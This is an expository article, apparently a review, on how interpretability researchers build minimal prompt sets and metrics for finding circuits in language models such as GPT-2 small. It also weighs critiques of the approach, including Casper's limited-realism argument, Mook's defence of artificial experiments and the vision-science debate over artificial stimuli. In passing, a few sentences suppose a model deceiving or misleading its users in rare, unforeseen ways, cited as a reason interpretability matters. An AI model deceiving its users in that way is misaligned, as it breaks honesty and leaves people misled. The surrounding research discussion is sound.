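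Requiring matched prompts can leave little material, and it can conflict with the need for prompts that the model answers reliably. Zhang and Nanda wanted pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", with the same kind of subject and the same length. They assembled 145 pairs from an existing collection, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, completed only 49 per cent of the prompts correctly on average.

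Real exam questions are even harder to match. One MIB task uses school science questions, each worded differently. Mueller and colleagues change the order or labels of the answers but not the content, because the questions share no template for identifying which token to replace.

### Answers of one token

Restricting answers to a single token avoids sampling noise and differences in later text. But tokenizers differ, so a name that is one token in GPT-2 may be two in another model. Mueller and colleagues tested each name after "I am" and kept only those that were one token in all the models they studied. For subtraction, they used only problems with positive results, because a minus sign could add a token.

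Two of the four models split numbers into digits. Each of these models generates as many tokens as the correct answer has, and its output must match that answer exactly.

Requiring each name to be a single token favours common English names over rare ones, because common words are more likely to be single tokens. It also excludes whatever a model does to keep the tokens of a longer name together while copying it.

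### Balanced names and order

A model may prefer one name to another regardless of the sentence. Suppose it always gives "Mary" a logit b points higher than "John", and the meaning of the sentence adds s points in favour of the right name. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name is then

Mary is right: s + b

John is right: s − b

The average of the two is s, so the preference cancels if each name is right equally often. If "Mary" were always right, a head that only made that name more likely would seem to help solve the task. The order of the names must be balanced too, because otherwise a head that only copies the second name could appear to find the recipient.

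Such shortcuts can go unnoticed in more elaborate tasks. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) used a task in which a model reads statements such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", then decides whether Hannah is a snick. In an early version, every question whose correct answer was "false" asked about a category that the statements never mentioned, so a model could get all 800 questions right without any reasoning by answering "true" whenever the category had appeared. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8 per cent on that version but only 73.6 per cent on the corrected one.

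In ordinary text, many such regularities are real, and a good language model makes use of them. Balancing treats them as noise.

### The replacement prompt

Because the second prompt determines what patching can find, Mueller and colleagues provide eight replacement prompts for each IOI prompt. To find circuits, they use the one where a third person does the giving, so that there is no single right answer. To find where the model represents the order or identity of the names, they use replacements that swap the names.

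Zhang and Nanda show that what patching finds can depend heavily on which names are changed. When they changed only the second mention of the giver, patching found at most one of the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small. When they changed the first two names instead, nearly every version of the method found all three. They recommend trying several such changes.

A replacement can also be too hard for the model. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B both score 100 per cent on a task by Mueller and colleagues about the colours of objects. When the researchers replaced the answer letters A to D with random letters, the scores fell to 70 per cent for Gemma and 52 per cent for Qwen. An activation from such a prompt may reflect the model's difficulty with the task as well as the other answer.

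### Scoring a set of right answers

The logit difference compares one right token with one wrong token, but some simple questions have many right answers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible next token.

Hanna and colleagues filled the template with 120 nouns for things that last, such as wars and pilgrimages, and with start years from the 12th to the 18th century. They excluded every common year, such as 1700, that GPT-2's tokenizer turns into one token, because the model never receives "17" followed by a separate "00" in normal text. They also excluded the first and last remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

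Their main score adds up the probabilities of all valid years and subtracts those of all invalid ones:

score = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

YY stands for the last two digits of the start year. Suppose YY is 32, and the model assigns a total probability of 0.88 to years above 32, 0.06 to the other years, and 0.06 to everything that isn't a year. The score is 0.88 − 0.06 = 0.82. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts.

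A model that always answered "99" would score 1 on this measure while ignoring the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. For 1732, this is p(33) − p(31). That model would score 0 here, while GPT-2 small scores 0.060, so its answers depend on the start year.

For the replacement prompt, they changed the start year to 01, as in "from the year 1701 to the year 17". Nearly every end year is then valid, so a component that receives this input makes years that are wrong for the original prompt more likely, along with the right ones, and the score falls. They found a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads pass on the start year, and the MLP layers together make later years more likely. When everything outside the circuit received the 01 prompts,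 the model scored 0.727, about 89 per cent of its original score. When only the circuit received them, the score was −0.366.

The sum does not depend on how the model spreads probability among the valid years, so a component that only moved probability from 1790 to 1740 would leave the score unchanged. GPT-2 gives less probability to years more than about 15 or 20 after the start, probably because it has learned how long wars and similar events last. Leaving this knowledge out of the score is useful for studying greater-than, but it is arguably just as much a part of completing the sentence.

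The template also always gives the earlier year first. A mechanism that raised the probability of later years regardless of the sentence's meaning would pass both measures, and GPT-2's mechanism partly works this way. When Hanna and colleagues gave the year something ended and asked for the year it started, the model still gave later years higher probability and used the same circuit.

Unlike the logit difference, a score that adds up probabilities can fall simply because probability moves from years to other words. If an ablation moved half of every year's probability to other words, the score in the example above would fall from 0.82 to 0.41, although the model would favour valid years over invalid ones as strongly as before. The prompt reduces this problem by ending in the middle of a year, where few other words fit.

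### Matching the score to the answers

*Beyond Patching* lists which scores suit each of its tasks. Grouped by the kind of answer, the list comes to this:

| Kind of answer | Tasks | Logit difference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single tokens | IOI, two pronoun tasks, "is" or "are", colours or objects, professions | Yes | Yes |
| Two names, possibly of several tokens | The country of a capital, a person's citizenship | First token only | First token only |
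| Singular or plural verbs, about 1,100 pairs | Two further tasks on subject-verb agreement | Approximate | Summed over all the verbs |
| Valid or invalid numbers | Greater-than with years, greater-than with prices | Approximate | Summed over all the numbers |

The approximation for years compares only the first valid year with 01. It ignores most of the answers, so a component that raised the first valid year, 33, but no later year would look as useful as one that raised every valid year.

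The two forms of the subject-verb agreement task differ in their sentences as well as their scoring. The version in which the only answers are "is" and "are" leaves out all sentences in which a second noun could mislead the model. Linzen and colleagues had found those sentences to be the best evidence that a network has learned grammar. The simpler version is easier to compare with other two-answer tasks, but it is less demanding for the model.

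### When no answer is right

Sums can also measure which of two meanings a model is using. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". "Old" or "sick" suggests that he is dying, "angry" or "mad" suggests that he is kicking a container, and neither reading is wrong. The study used 245 idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible.

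To decide which words count for which reading, they wrote two paraphrases of each sentence with the help of a large model, Llama 3.3 70B. The figurative paraphrase was "He would die because he was so", and the literal one replaced "bucket" with "container". They gave both to Llama and subtracted the literal paraphrase's logits from the figurative one's. The 20 tokens with the highest differences became the figurative set, and the 20 with the lowest became the literal set. For each sentence, they then added up the probabilities of the tokens in each set.

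Keeping the two sums separate shows whether an ablation changes the meaning or just damages the model, since general damage would tend to lower both. In Llama 3.2 1B, Oh and colleagues ablated the attention heads of one early layer at the words of the idiom. The figurative sum fell by 0.30 and the literal sum rose by 0.16, so these heads seem to promote the figurative reading. The measurement depends on the word lists, however, and misses any continuation that isn't among the 40 tokens, even one that fits one meaning perfectly.

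### Four tasks and a hidden test

MIB combines most of these steps, with less control in the more realistic tasks.

The IOI prompts use 43 templates, 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects. The arithmetic task has about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions with numbers of up to two digits. The replacements can change a single digit, or change whether the sum requires carrying. The colour task has 260 questions of the form "A box is brown. What color is a box?", each with four options. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to find the right letter. The science task has about 7,500 questions from an existing test, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which require knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply.

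A method for finding circuits may do well on the prompts used to develop it only because it fits their peculiarities. Mueller and colleagues divided the IOI templates, names, places and objects into four groups that don't overlap. One is for finding circuits, one for adjusting the method, and one for public tests. The fourth is private, and other researchers have to submit their circuits to be tested on it. A circuit that works only for certain names should fail on the private prompts. But those prompts are still sentences about one person giving something to another, so the test can't show whether the circuit matters for other kinds of text.

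On the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B solves every IOI prompt when it is forced to choose between the two names, but when it may choose any token, it gives the right name in only 69 per cent of cases, fewer than the much smaller GPT-2 small. In the remaining prompts, almost a third of the total, the token Llama would write next is neither name, so the logit difference ignores it.

### Floors, ceilings and control heads

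Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on a task in which the model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The model was right 99.5 per cent of the time. When accuracy is that high, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing a single answer. On simple additions, the model got none right, so accuracy couldn't fall any further. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which can change in both cases.

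Plain probability also has a floor, which is why Zhang and Nanda missed one of the negative name movers when they used it to measure the effect of patching with swapped names. The original answer already had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that. When they replaced all the names with random ones, the probability was 0.0005 and they missed both negative name movers, though they could still detect them using the logit difference.

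If a researcher tests 144 heads and reports the five with the largest effects, some of those effects may be large by luck. Huang therefore chose the top five on half of the prompts and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, making the word about a third less likely. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029. Four of the top five were in the first two layers, where an ablation might disturb almost anything, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers, whose average effect was 0.051. None of the random or layer-matched sets had as large an effect as the original five.

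This shows that the five heads matter for copying, but they might matter just as much for other tasks. Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying and got 0.139, which random sets of heads equalled or exceeded about 8 per cent of the time. With 500 prompts instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched it 27 per cent of the time. Addition is perhaps a poor comparison, since the model can't add and so has no working mechanism to disrupt. Still, a carefully controlled prompt did not by itself show that the heads were specific to copying.

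Oh and colleagues used a similar control. They recorded the activations of their selected components on the sentence with the idiom and patched them into the literal paraphrase. The figurative sum rose by 0.17 and the literal sum fell by 0.29. When they patched randomly chosen components instead, both sums changed by less than 0.01.

### What the prompts leave undecided

Two researchers can use the same prompts and model and still reach different conclusions if they corrupt the prompts differently. Kevin Meng and others had argued that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers, while it processes the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on their matched facts. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with random noise, as in the original study, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped in another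 subject. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

The choice of score also affected the results. With swapped subjects, the last token of the subject appeared 4.33 times as important as the tokens in the middle when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, but they don't conclude that the results with noise are false, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

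*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to insert in their place, at which token positions, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the earlier studies it compares, including those on IOI and greater-than, made all six choices in the same way. The scores of the IOI and greater-than circuits, 87 and about 89 per cent, are not comparable because the IOI study inserted average activations and the greater-than study inserted activations from the 01 prompts.

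An ablation may also remove something other than what the researcher intended. GPT-2 computes a separate result for each head in a layer, places the results side by side, and then mixes them with a matrix. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head's share of the numbers after the mixing, when every number could already contain contributions from all the heads. No choice of prompts would have revealed this mistake. Zeroing the numbers before the mixing gave effects that had a correlation of only 0.057 with the original ones, and the two sets shared none of their top five heads.

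### Answer labels

Answer labels can themselves become a confound. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested whether a language model has separate machinery for logic by asking Qwen3-8B to label short arguments "1" if valid and "2" if invalid. At each of several layers, they then searched for a few directions in the residual stream that were enough to preserve the model's answers when they replaced everything else with an average.

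Most of their comparison tasks, which tested memory and factual knowledge among other things, also used "1" and "2" as labels. This keeps the format constant, but directions that only help the model choose between those two digits would matter for every task. To check for this, they asked the same factual questions with "A" and "B" instead. Without any intervention, accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

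At the last layer examined, removing the two directions found for logic reduced accuracy on the factual questions to zero when the labels were "1" and "2" but had no effect when they were "A" and "B", so these directions evidently carried the choice of digit. At layer 22, removing two directions reduced accuracy on logic to about chance but left accuracy on the factual questions largely intact with either set of labels, so the directions there can't just carry the choice of digit.

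One comparison task needed letters as option labels from the start. The model received three digits and had to identify the one that differed from the other two. If the options had been numbered, a reply of "1" could have meant either the first option or the digit itself.

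## What does the objection of limited realism say, and how is it answered?

Psychologists had a similar dispute about laboratory research on memory. In 1978 Ulric Neisser complained that this research had produced few new discoveries, neglected questions of practical importance, and used materials far removed from daily life. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that defenders of laboratory research reacted strongly and the argument went on for years.

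The limited-realism objection is that results from minimal tasks reveal little about models in ordinary use. Stephen Casper of MIT made a detailed case for it in 2023, criticizing several of the best-known studies of the time, which covered curve detection in image models, induction heads, indirect object identification (IOI) and modular addition. The objection combines several claims, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

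### Choosing tasks that work

Casper complains that these studies did not explain in detail how the researchers chose their tasks or argue that the tasks mattered for AI safety. If researchers try several tasks and write about the one that gives a clean result, readers will overestimate the methods. Casper likens this to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many statistical tests and reports only the significant results.

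The charge needs some qualification for IOI, since Wang and colleagues gave reasons for choosing the task. But one reason was that people can understand an algorithm that solves it, so they came close to admitting that they chose it because they expected to succeed.

The comparison with p-hacking is also only partly right, because choosing an easy task makes a true result look typical rather than making a false result look true. GPT-2 small succeeds on IOI far too consistently for it to be luck. The choice of task distorts conclusions about how many of a model's behaviours have a circuit that people can follow. If a group tried twenty tasks and published the only one that worked, the circuit would still be real, but the methods would have succeeded on only 5 per cent of the tasks.

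Casper also suspects that some circuits may be artefacts. In 2020 Ramanujan and others showed that you can get a network to do a task just by deleting the weights that don't help with it. Perhaps anyone who searches a large network for parts that help with IOI will find some. This worry is weaker for the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues also checked what individual heads do. Their circuit even includes the negative name movers, which a search that kept only helpful parts would have discarded.

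One way to answer the charge of cherry-picking is to let a critic choose the tasks. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes such a trial, in which Casper trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged others to work out the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges.

The first network classified images of handwritten digits. Its rule was to label an image 1 if it was very similar or very dissimilar to one particular picture, and 0 if it was in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the second-to-last layer had developed detectors for that picture and "anti-detectors" for its opposite, and that the network answered 1 when either kind responded. Casper calls this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The test was slightly easier than intended because Casper had published the picture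 as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule without looking inside the network.

The second network, a one-layer transformer, was trained to sort pairs of numbers into two categories by an arbitrary formula with squares, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover the formula, and argued that recovering it from the network wasn't feasible. They showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the vectors representing the input numbers and very little on the attention layer. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. Casper accepted this as a solution, but concluded that studies of hand-picked tasks may have spread a false idea that networks contain neat programs. Two tiny networks can't settle how common interpolation is, but they do show that researchers can sometimes explain a network that contains no neat algorithm.

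### Mechanisms that a person can guess

Casper argues that minimal tasks give researchers an unrealistic advantage because their mechanisms are easy to guess. For example, before anyone looked inside GPT-2 small, it was easy to propose that the model finds the name that occurs only once. People use neural networks for problems they don't know how to program, so a problem of practical interest will rarely have an obvious mechanism to look for. Casper also expects that the failures of advanced systems in high-stakes settings won't come from trivial mechanisms. On this view, minimal tasks let researchers skip the hard part, which is thinking of the right hypothesis.

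But people who can guess a rule may not be able to guess how a network carries it out. Few would have predicted the negative or backup name movers. The network that learned modular addition, which is on Casper's own list, is an even better counterexample, because its use of Fourier transforms was a surprise. Curve detection fits the complaint better, since that network built curves out of edges, much as one would expect.

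Researchers can also use a task with a known answer to check a method. If patching couldn't find the heads that copy a name in a sentence about apples, they would have little reason to trust it on a behaviour that nobody understands.

Casper's prediction about failures is harder to assess. Some failures have quite simple causes, such as the misleading nouns in the agreement task of Linzen and colleagues. But there the researchers knew what kind of mistake to suspect. They wouldn't know this if a model misled its users in a way nobody had thought of.

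Casper therefore argued in 2023 that the only mechanistic work that deserved priority was on generating hypotheses automatically. One reader replied that full automation was too high a bar, and suggested it would be enough for human labour to grow much more slowly than the size of the network, for instance logarithmically.

### A rule that picks the wrong name

Casper's most concrete argument is a counterexample in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. The text ends with "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to", and the next word should be "Charlie". Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the published rule, which discards repeated names, leaves only Alice. Casper gave the text to GPT-2 small, which correctly answered "Charlie".

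The rule therefore can't be a general account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in English. Casper concludes that the study was about IOI on a restricted set of sentences and doesn't explain the model's ability outside that set.

Wang and colleagues could reply that they only claimed their circuit describes one set of prompts. The example also counts against the rule more than against the circuit. The rule summarizes in words what 26 heads do together when one name is repeated, and it isn't obvious what the same heads would do with two repeated names. Casper ran the whole model, whereas a direct test would run the circuit alone on the same text. If the circuit predicted "Alice", other parts of the model would have to be supplying the right name. If it predicted "Charlie", the rule would be wrong, but the circuit would be more general than the published account of it.

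The example doesn't show why GPT-2 small gets the answer right, either. The model may track who wants the skates, link "Charlie" to "roller skates" because the words are close together, or pick the last name other than the giver's. If the text also mentioned, just before Bob gives the present, that Alice wanted a book, a model that picks the last other name would switch to Alice, while the other two explanations would still predict Charlie. To separate all three, a researcher would have to write many such variants in matched pairs, which would be a new controlled minimal task.

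### Sentences that hardly ever occur

In an online discussion, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, raised a different problem. The researcher had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and thought that IOI in its exact form was far from central to it. Training improves a model at predicting the text it sees, so a kind of sentence that hardly ever occurs has little influence on the model. GPT-2 small may therefore solve IOI only as a by-product of something else, and describing its heads in terms of IOI could then miss what they mostly do.

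Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described a case like this in the same discussion. In the company's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. Olah immediately saw interesting patterns and began to form a partial explanation. The explanation failed when Olah went back to the full range of training text, because the components also did other things there, often as their main function. Olah calls this a very casual investigation and gives no figures, so it is better taken as a warning than as a finding.

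Olah suspects the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A neuron can then take part in several circuits. A narrow set of prompts activates only some of these circuits, so the researcher doesn't see the rest.

But a rare kind of sentence can still rely on a common mechanism. If GPT-2 small saw hardly any IOI sentences in training and can still solve them, it must be using a mechanism that was useful for other text, perhaps for the many passages that repeat names. The critics still have a point, because if the attention heads serve a broader purpose, IOI prompts reveal only part of it, and researchers have to study ordinary text to find the rest.

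Rare behaviour can matter more than how a model handles ordinary text. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including a case. A researcher who already knew of the behaviour would do better to write prompts that bring it out, even if those prompts were untypical. The Redwood researcher agrees that people should be able to explain strange behaviour in a narrow setting, but expects the explanation will usually have to refer to what the model does more broadly.

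### Models too large for a short explanation

Some critics think better tasks would hardly help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather and the brain, where countless weak interactions produce the behaviour. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, it should be possible to build a vastly smaller model that does the same.

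Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any short explanation leaves out unusual cases, and that those are often the dangerous ones. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

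The argument from size is a good one against a complete explanation of a model, but much weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can be simple even if the whole model isn't. For example, a paragraph about how GPT-2 small picks a name can't replace the model, but it isn't meant to. Size also may not be the main difficulty, since Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no neat algorithm in Casper's second network, which had only one layer.

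The point about unusual cases is more troubling because it already applies to IOI. Zhang and colleagues found that the published circuit seldom reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes. Even on one of the simplest tasks in the field, then, the explanation covers the usual case but misses most of the exceptions, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict.

Their comparison with the weather also gives some support to minimal tasks. Forecasters don't trace molecules, but they rely on laws of heat and pressure that physicists worked out partly by studying gases in closed vessels, under conditions that never occur outdoors.

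### What can happen and how often it happens

*In Defense of External Invalidity*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Douglas Mook, defends artificial experiments against critics, who often dismiss a study because its setting or participants are unlike the real world. Mook replies that the experimenters may never have intended to generalize to the real world in that way. Some want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and others want to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When experimenters do generalize, an artificial setting sometimes strengthens their case.

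Mook's point about what can happen is probably the most useful one for language models. The claim that certain heads in GPT-2 small can copy a name from earlier in a sentence is an existence claim. One well-controlled set of prompts is enough to establish it, and finding that the heads do something else in other texts wouldn't refute it. It does require internal validity, which means the researcher has to be sure that the heads, and not a difference in length, wording or topic, caused the change in the output.

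The claim that these heads mainly copy names is a prevalence claim, and so is the claim that most behaviours of language models have circuits people can follow. Testing such claims requires data that represent the texts or behaviours in question, and a carefully designed template is no substitute. Suppose a head copies the name in every IOI prompt, but such sentences make up only 1 in 10,000 of the places in ordinary text where the head is active. The study would then fully support the existence claim but account for only 0.01 per cent of the head's activity.

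Claims about prevalence also need internal validity. If a researcher can't tell for a single sentence whether an ablation changed the answer or only its style, measuring more sentences won't help, because the same ambiguity will affect all of them.

Cherry-picking tasks seriously weakens claims about how common a mechanism is, but it barely affects a sound claim that the mechanism exists. The Charlie example refutes a general claim about English that the IOI study didn't make. Olah's experience with arithmetic is a reason not to infer "these are the arithmetic components" from "these components do arithmetic".

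An existence claim still has to be about something worth knowing. The IOI study is interesting because it gave evidence that a model trained on ordinary web text contains a multi-step mechanism that people can mostly follow. The model's ability to predict "Mary" in a sentence about apples is unsurprising by itself. If a minimal task showed that a model could deceive its users, that would be important even if the deception happened very rarely.

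Mook's other two points don't apply equally well to the IOI study. The study was largely exploratory and wasn't testing a theory that had predicted a particular circuit, so Wang and colleagues can't defend the artificial prompts as a test of such a theory. Mook's point that an artificial setting can strengthen a generalization applies better. The IOI templates combine names, places and objects at random, so the model can't succeed by remembering who usually gives what to whom. Success on such odd sentences is therefore better evidence of a general ability than success on familiar ones.

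Psychologists have also examined how well laboratory findings hold up elsewhere. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, the researcher Mitchell reports that findings on gender differences held up particularly poorly under more realistic conditions, and concludes that one has to judge external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting". *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on experiments about aggression, also treats external validity as an empirical question. It argues that generalization depends on what a situation means to the participants, and that a laboratory need not look like everyday life.

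For a language model, the counterpart would be whether an artificial prompt triggers the same computation as ordinary text, even if the prompt looks strange. Psychologists can only infer what a situation means to someone, but interpretability researchers can record and patch the activations in both cases. Interpretability researchers are therefore better able to answer this question and have less excuse for leaving it open.

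Even if every study is sound, a field can still have what psychologists and experimental economists call the mutual-internal-validity problem. Experiments give rise to theories, the theories shape the next experiments, and eventually the two fit each other well but fit nothing else. Interpretability risks the same problem if researchers develop a method on IOI, judge it by whether it recovers the IOI circuit, and then choose new tasks that suit the method.

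### Gratings and photographs

Vision researchers have had a similar argument about which images to use in experiments. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to features such as the position, orientation and size of what an animal sees. Researchers had traditionally studied these neurons with bars, points of light and striped patterns known as gratings. By 2005, photographs and films of natural scenes had become a common alternative. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argued that this shift was a mistake.

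Rust and Movshon argue partly from history. Older models treated a neuron roughly as a filter that responds strongly to patterns resembling the filter. Researchers later discovered much that these models had missed. For example, neurons adjust their sensitivity to the contrast around them, their responses depend on what the animal has recently seen, and a pattern just outside the area a neuron normally responds to can suppress its activity. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers made all of these discoveries with artificial rather than natural stimuli.

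Rust and Movshon also argue that natural images introduce confounds, because the features in a photograph are correlated with one another. If a neuron fires when a certain shape appears, the cause may be the shape or something that usually appears with it. To correct for this, researchers have to assume something about how the neuron works, which is what they were trying to find out. One ambitious study with natural images explained only a small fraction of the variation in the neurons' responses. Rust and Movshon think such analyses more likely left out known mechanisms, whereas some people took the results as a sign that vision science had missed something fundamental.

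Rust and Movshon think researchers should build their models with artificial stimuli and then test them on photographs of natural scenes, a test they regard as the benchmark for success. If a model fails, researchers can't tell from the photographs what is missing, so they have to return to stimuli designed to test specific ideas. Rust and Movshon make an exception for brain areas about which little is known, where natural stimuli may be the best way to begin.

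Felsen and Dan (2005) took the opposing view in the same issue of the journal. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, they argue that understanding how the brain processes natural scenes requires knowing how neurons respond to natural stimuli. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* later gave Rust and Movshon some support. It warns that large collections of natural images can misrepresent basic visual phenomena such as masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Artificial stimuli showed how to correct a model of this effect, and the corrected model still did well on the natural images. The debate continued with a Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. Its organizers remark in the announcement that the vast majority of experiments still use very artificial stimuli, although realistic ones have never been easier to produce.

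The point about confounds applies to text almost unchanged. Real sentences also contain many helpful correlations, which is why the nouns-only network of Linzen and colleagues did so well.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Nearly every photograph contains edges, and a grating presents them in isolation. Sentences about someone giving something to one of two people are not building blocks of ordinary text in that sense. Simpler operations, such as detecting a repeated word, are better candidates, and the IOI circuit contains heads that do this. The analogy therefore supports studying those operations more than studying the task as a whole.

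Anyone who cites Rust and Movshon in defence of minimal tasks also has to accept their call to test the resulting model on natural material. Wang and colleagues did only a little of this. Such tests are easier to run in GPT-2 small than in a brain, because anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can run any text through it and patch any head, while a neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of cells for a limited time.

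### Why not train a toy model?

If artificial prompts are acceptable, researchers could go further and train a small toy model on the task alone. The Redwood researcher asked whether studying a real model on narrow prompts was any better than this, and Olah replied that the toy model might even be preferable. In a real model, circuits that the prompts don't activate may make the explanation misleading without anyone noticing. A toy model has learned only from the prompts in the study, so an explanation of it is probably close to the truth. It is uncertain whether researchers can learn anything about real models from it, but that uncertainty is obvious to everyone.

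Researchers can misread toy models too. Olah acknowledges that a software bug led researchers to misunderstand the induction heads in the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained toy models on a version of IOI with all the ordinary words removed. Each prompt consists of a start marker, two names, one of the names again, and a marker where the model gives its answer. The correct answer is "John" after "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" after "John Mary John". Six names give 30 ordered pairs, each with two possible continuations, and Adhikari trained the models on all 60 resulting prompts. The models had attention heads but no MLP layers, and each token's vector had only eight numbers.

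A model with one layer and one head could tell which two names were in the prompt, but gave each of them a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer, and no more parameters than before, the model solved the task perfectly. If r and w stand for the vectors of the right and the wrong name, the first head contributes roughly r + w and the second roughly r − w. The model adds them up:

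(r + w) + (r − w) = 2r

The wrong name cancels out, leaving the right one. The real contributions are less tidy because the second head also adds a little of r + w.

GPT-2 small does the task quite differently, through a chain of heads across several layers. A researcher who had studied only the toy model would have understood it correctly but been wrong about GPT-2 small. This is a strong reason to study real models, even on narrow prompts. Toy models also differ from one another. The two heads in the toy model above work side by side, but when Adhikari trained a model with two layers of one head each, the second head relied on information that the first had gathered.

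Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be needlessly complex because the models have to do many things at once, and that training on one task reveals a simpler mechanism. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and GPT-2 small's circuit may instead be more complex because it has to handle many more names, in different places and with other words in between. Fixed positions make the toy task easier, since a two-head model that Adhikari trained without positional information reached only about 70 per cent accuracy. Adhikari didn't try longer or more varied prompts, and leaves open how complex the sentences would have to be before a network needed a chain of steps like GPT-2 small's.

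Toy models have helped researchers understand real ones in at least one case. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in two-layer models, and the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small turned out to contain four of them. Already knowing about these heads made the larger circuit easier to understand.

### Cheap tests for new methods

Toy problems also have practical advantages, as one reader pointed out in response to Casper's account of the challenges. Each attempt takes few resources, so more people can work on them, and researchers can deal with one difficulty at a time. New methods often don't work well enough at first to justify a large experiment. Testing them on a standard set of toy problems can show which ones deserve further work, and researchers can discard those that later fail on larger models.

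People still use toy problems in this way. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which was still running in 2026, publishes a new one each month, apart from a summer break. Each puzzle is a small network trained on a simple task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and solvers try to work out the algorithm it has learned.

Tests on small networks are better for ruling out methods than for showing that they will work on larger ones. A method that can't explain a network with one layer probably won't explain one with a hundred, but a method may succeed on a small network because of properties that large networks lack, such as having enough neurons for every feature. Olah describes most circuits research fairly modestly, as case studies that build skills and provide starting points for when researchers have dealt with superposition.

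Casper replied to the reader that toy problems, cherry-picked tasks and methods that don't scale had helped to make the field relatively unproductive. But Casper doesn't want researchers to give up exploratory work, including work on toy models, and praises the ablation tests in the IOI study. Casper objects that such work takes up most of the field's effort and that researchers don't always make clear that it is exploratory. In Casper's view, researchers who do such work owe their readers a believable account of how useful methods might eventually come out of it. If that account relies on a later step that nobody has taken up, Casper suggests that perhaps someone should take it up.

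## Does a circuit found on one template hold for other wordings and models?

A circuit found on one template usually holds in part for other wordings and models. When researchers reword a task, the same attention heads often stay involved, but the original circuit tends to reproduce the model's behavior less well than a circuit found on the new wording would. Across models, similar procedures appear in different heads. The apparent size of these differences also depends on how researchers find and compare circuits.

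### Sentences that repeat both names

Casper's sentence about Charlie and the roller skates showed that GPT-2 small can name the right person where the published rule for indirect object identification (IOI) gives the wrong one, but Casper ran only the whole model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit by itself, on sentences that break the rule in a similar way. They added short sentences to "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", placing them before John gives the drink. The right answer is always "Mary", the indirect object (IO). The DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy.", and the TripleIO prompts add "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench."

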